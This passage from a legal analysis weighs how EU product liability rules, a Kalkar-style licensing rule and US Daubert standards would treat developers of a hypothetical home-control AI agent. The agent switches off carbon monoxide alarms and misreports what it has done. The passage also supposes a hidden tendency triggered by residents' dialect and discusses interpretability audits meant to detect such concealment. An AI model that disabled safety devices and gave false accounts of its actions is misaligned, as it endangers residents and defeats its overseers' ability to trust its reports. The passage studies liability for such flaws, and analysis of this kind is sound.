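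The residents can instead describe the danger more narrowly, as in the backup case, here as agents that misreport what they have done. A home-control agent is a new use of the same kind of system. On this description the defence probably fails for A, B and C, which would then owe the same compensation despite their different audits.

The result would be different for a tendency that nobody had described. If, for example, an accident of training had led the agent to switch off alarms only in homes where residents spoke a certain dialect, the case would depend on the developers' audits and the blind trial. B would still lose if its tools had revealed signs of the pattern, A would have little evidence to offer, and C would have a real chance of winning.

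### What an audit result is worth

Suppose 5 per cent of comparable models are flawed, and the audit flags 50 per cent of flawed models and 10 per cent of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The audit flags 25 flawed models and 95 sound ones, so about 21 per cent of flagged models (25 of 120) are flawed. It clears 25 flawed models and 855 sound ones, so about 2.8 per cent of cleared models (25 of 880) are flawed.

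In general, if p is the share of flawed models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(flawed | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

P(flawed | clean audit) = p·(1 − d) / (p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

The clean audit nearly halves C's risk, from 5 to 2.8 per cent. B's alarm raises the risk fourfold, but about four out of five such alarms are false. Both results depend heavily on p, which nobody has measured for released models. The table changes only the assumed value of p and keeps the detection and false-alarm rates the same.

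| Share of models that are flawed | Flawed after a clean audit | Flawed after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 20% | 12% | 56% |

An expert can therefore make the same alarm look trivial or damning by choosing p. A judge should ask each expert to justify their value of p or to give results for a range of values.

The figures after an audit describe what a developer could reasonably believe before release. By the time of the lawsuit, the court knows that the model was flawed, so it would be a mistake for B to argue that there is only a 21 per cent chance of a defect. The detection rate is the useful figure for the development risk defence. If a method finds half of all flawed models, it is hard to claim that this flaw was undiscoverable, unless the developer can show that the method always misses flaws of that kind.

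In a claim based on fault, a court could use the 21 per cent to judge B's decision. Suppose B had followed up with a test in simulated houses that flags 80 per cent of flawed models and 1 per cent of sound ones. Suppose also that the two tests err independently. Of the 120 models with an alarm, the second test would flag 20 flawed models and about one sound one, and clear 5 flawed models and 94 sound ones. The result would have either raised the probability of a flaw from 21 per cent to about 95 per cent or lowered it to about 5 per cent, which makes releasing the product without the second test difficult to justify.

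The detection rate also affects A. If its resident sued for negligence in the United States, a 50 per cent chance of detection would fall just short of the proof of causation she needs. The chance that A would have dismissed an alarm makes causation even harder to prove.

### The same accident under a duty or a licensing rule

Under a state-of-the-art duty, the court would examine what each developer did, and the developers' audits would matter much more. Under a licensing rule like the one in Kalkar, an authority would decide before anyone was hurt. The EU has no such rule for AI models, so the table's last column is hypothetical.

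| | Development risk defence | State-of-the-art duty | Licence on the Kalkar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no audit | Fails if concealment is a known danger; otherwise hard to prove | Probably no breach for omitting white-box tools; a likely breach if A never compared reports with devices | Refused for lack of evidence |
| B, warning ignored | Almost certainly fails | Likely breach, because B left a warning unresolved | Refused until B resolves the warning |
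| C, nothing found | Fails if concealment is a known danger; otherwise the best chance of the three | Probably no breach | Uncertain |

C's position changes most. It would probably satisfy the duty but still have to compensate the resident under strict liability. Its clean audit would help it get a licence but might not be enough. The licensing authority would have to find that serious harm was practically excluded, and on the assumed figures there is still a 2.8 per cent chance that the model is flawed. If the audit methods cannot reduce this further, then under the strict reading of Kalkar, the lack of better methods does not entitle C to a licence.

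C could still obtain one by changing the product. Suppose a flawed model would cause ten serious injuries a year across 100,000 homes. If there is a 2.8 per cent chance that the model is flawed, the expected number is 0.28 injuries a year. If the agent cannot switch off a carbon monoxide alarm, nearly all of this risk disappears, whatever the model tends to conceal. An authority would probably insist on that restriction first, and might then consider an interpretability audit unnecessary for this harm.

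### Incentives to search, publish and sell

Strict liability gives developers a financial reason to search for flaws. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) shows that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has the right incentive to find out about risks before it acts. In the audit example, suppose each flawed model leads to €10 million in compensation. Without audits, 50 flawed models among 1,000 cost €500 million, or €500,000 per model. If developers audit every model, investigate all 120 alarms at €500,000 each and fix the 25 flaws they find, compensation falls by €250,000 per model and the investigations cost €60,000 per model, so an audit is worthwhile at any price below €190,000.

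The development risk defence weakens this incentive. If it succeeded in 40 per cent of cases regardless of any audit, the saving would fall to €150,000 per model, and an audit would be worthwhile only if it cost less than €90,000. Member states that exclude the defence would therefore encourage more research, provided companies stay in the market. The scholars Burton cites disagreed about how strict the directive is. Newdick argued that excusing all undiscoverable production defects would "emaciate the potential of the Directive". Stapleton thought the directive rarely imposes more than negligence liability in practice.

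Liability may also discourage companies from looking for defects. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wendy Wagner argued that American tort law rewards chemical manufacturers for not testing, because victims cannot prove causation without the missing research. The directive's objective standard weakens that incentive, but A may still do better than B in a claim based on fault, because A's resident has to show what an audit would have found.

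Polinsky and Shavell describe a related conflict in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know, but companies acquire more information if they may keep unfavourable results to themselves. This is an argument for limiting what a developer must hand over from an audit. A court could, for example, protect exploratory readings that the developer followed up properly. The directive has no such exception, and creating one would be risky because B would claim it too.

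Developers also have conflicting incentives over publication. A developer that publishes a detection method makes it accessible, which makes the defence harder for everyone to establish, including itself. On Burton's reading, a company that keeps the method in its laboratory makes the defence easier for its competitors. But secrecy weakens C's position, because a clean audit is persuasive only if the tool has a known detection rate, and a court will trust that rate more if outsiders have measured it. Developers that want credit for clean audits therefore have a reason to let others test their tools.

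Small developers may find the standard hardest to meet. The test is the same regardless of company size, and a firm that rents a large developer's model cannot examine its activations. The German commentator von Westphalen, whom Burton also cites, accepts that a producer may have to stop making an unsafe product, since costs are irrelevant to whether it is defective.

The directive offers small software companies some relief. If a small enterprise supplies a defective software component, the manufacturer of the finished product can agree in the contract not to recover the compensation from the supplier. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The agreement does not bind the resident, who can still sue the small company directly. A large manufacturer has little reason to agree unless it badly needs the component.

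Insurance could spread the risk if insurers are willing to offer it. Bird & Bird advises companies to check their policies for AI exclusions. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030, including whether product liability insurance is available. Until then, it is largely a guess whether the strict standard drives small developers out of the market or only raises their prices.

### Audit findings in an American court

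If the accident had happened in the United States, the judge would first decide whether a jury may hear the experts. Under *Daubert*, judges in federal courts and in the many states that follow them consider five main factors: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some states still rely mainly on general acceptance, a test that would currently exclude most white-box findings.

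The simulated-house experiment would be the resident's strongest evidence because anyone can repeat it, compare the summaries with the alarm's state and count the false ones. A probe with measured error rates might also meet the standard if the expert tested it on similar home-control agents. The labelled features from B's audit would be harder to defend as proof that the model was concealing something, because there is no agreed procedure for labelling them and no known false-positive rate for this use.

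The jury could still hear about the same features as evidence that B had been warned. The resident can show this with an internal message in which B's auditor warns of possible concealment, without proving that the auditor interpreted the feature correctly. B would then need its own expert to explain why the warning was unreliable, and that expert's method would have to pass the same test.

C would want to present its clean audit as evidence of care, which requires showing only that the audit took place and was reasonable. If C also wants an expert to testify that nobody could have found the tendency, the judge will ask how often the method misses flawed models. If the expert can't answer, the jury would have to trust the search without knowing how reliable it was.

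An audit could also be challenged because it was performed for the lawsuit. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts had developed their opinions through research independent of the litigation. The resident's expert could answer this objection by using a published method unchanged and having a team that knows nothing about the accident apply it.
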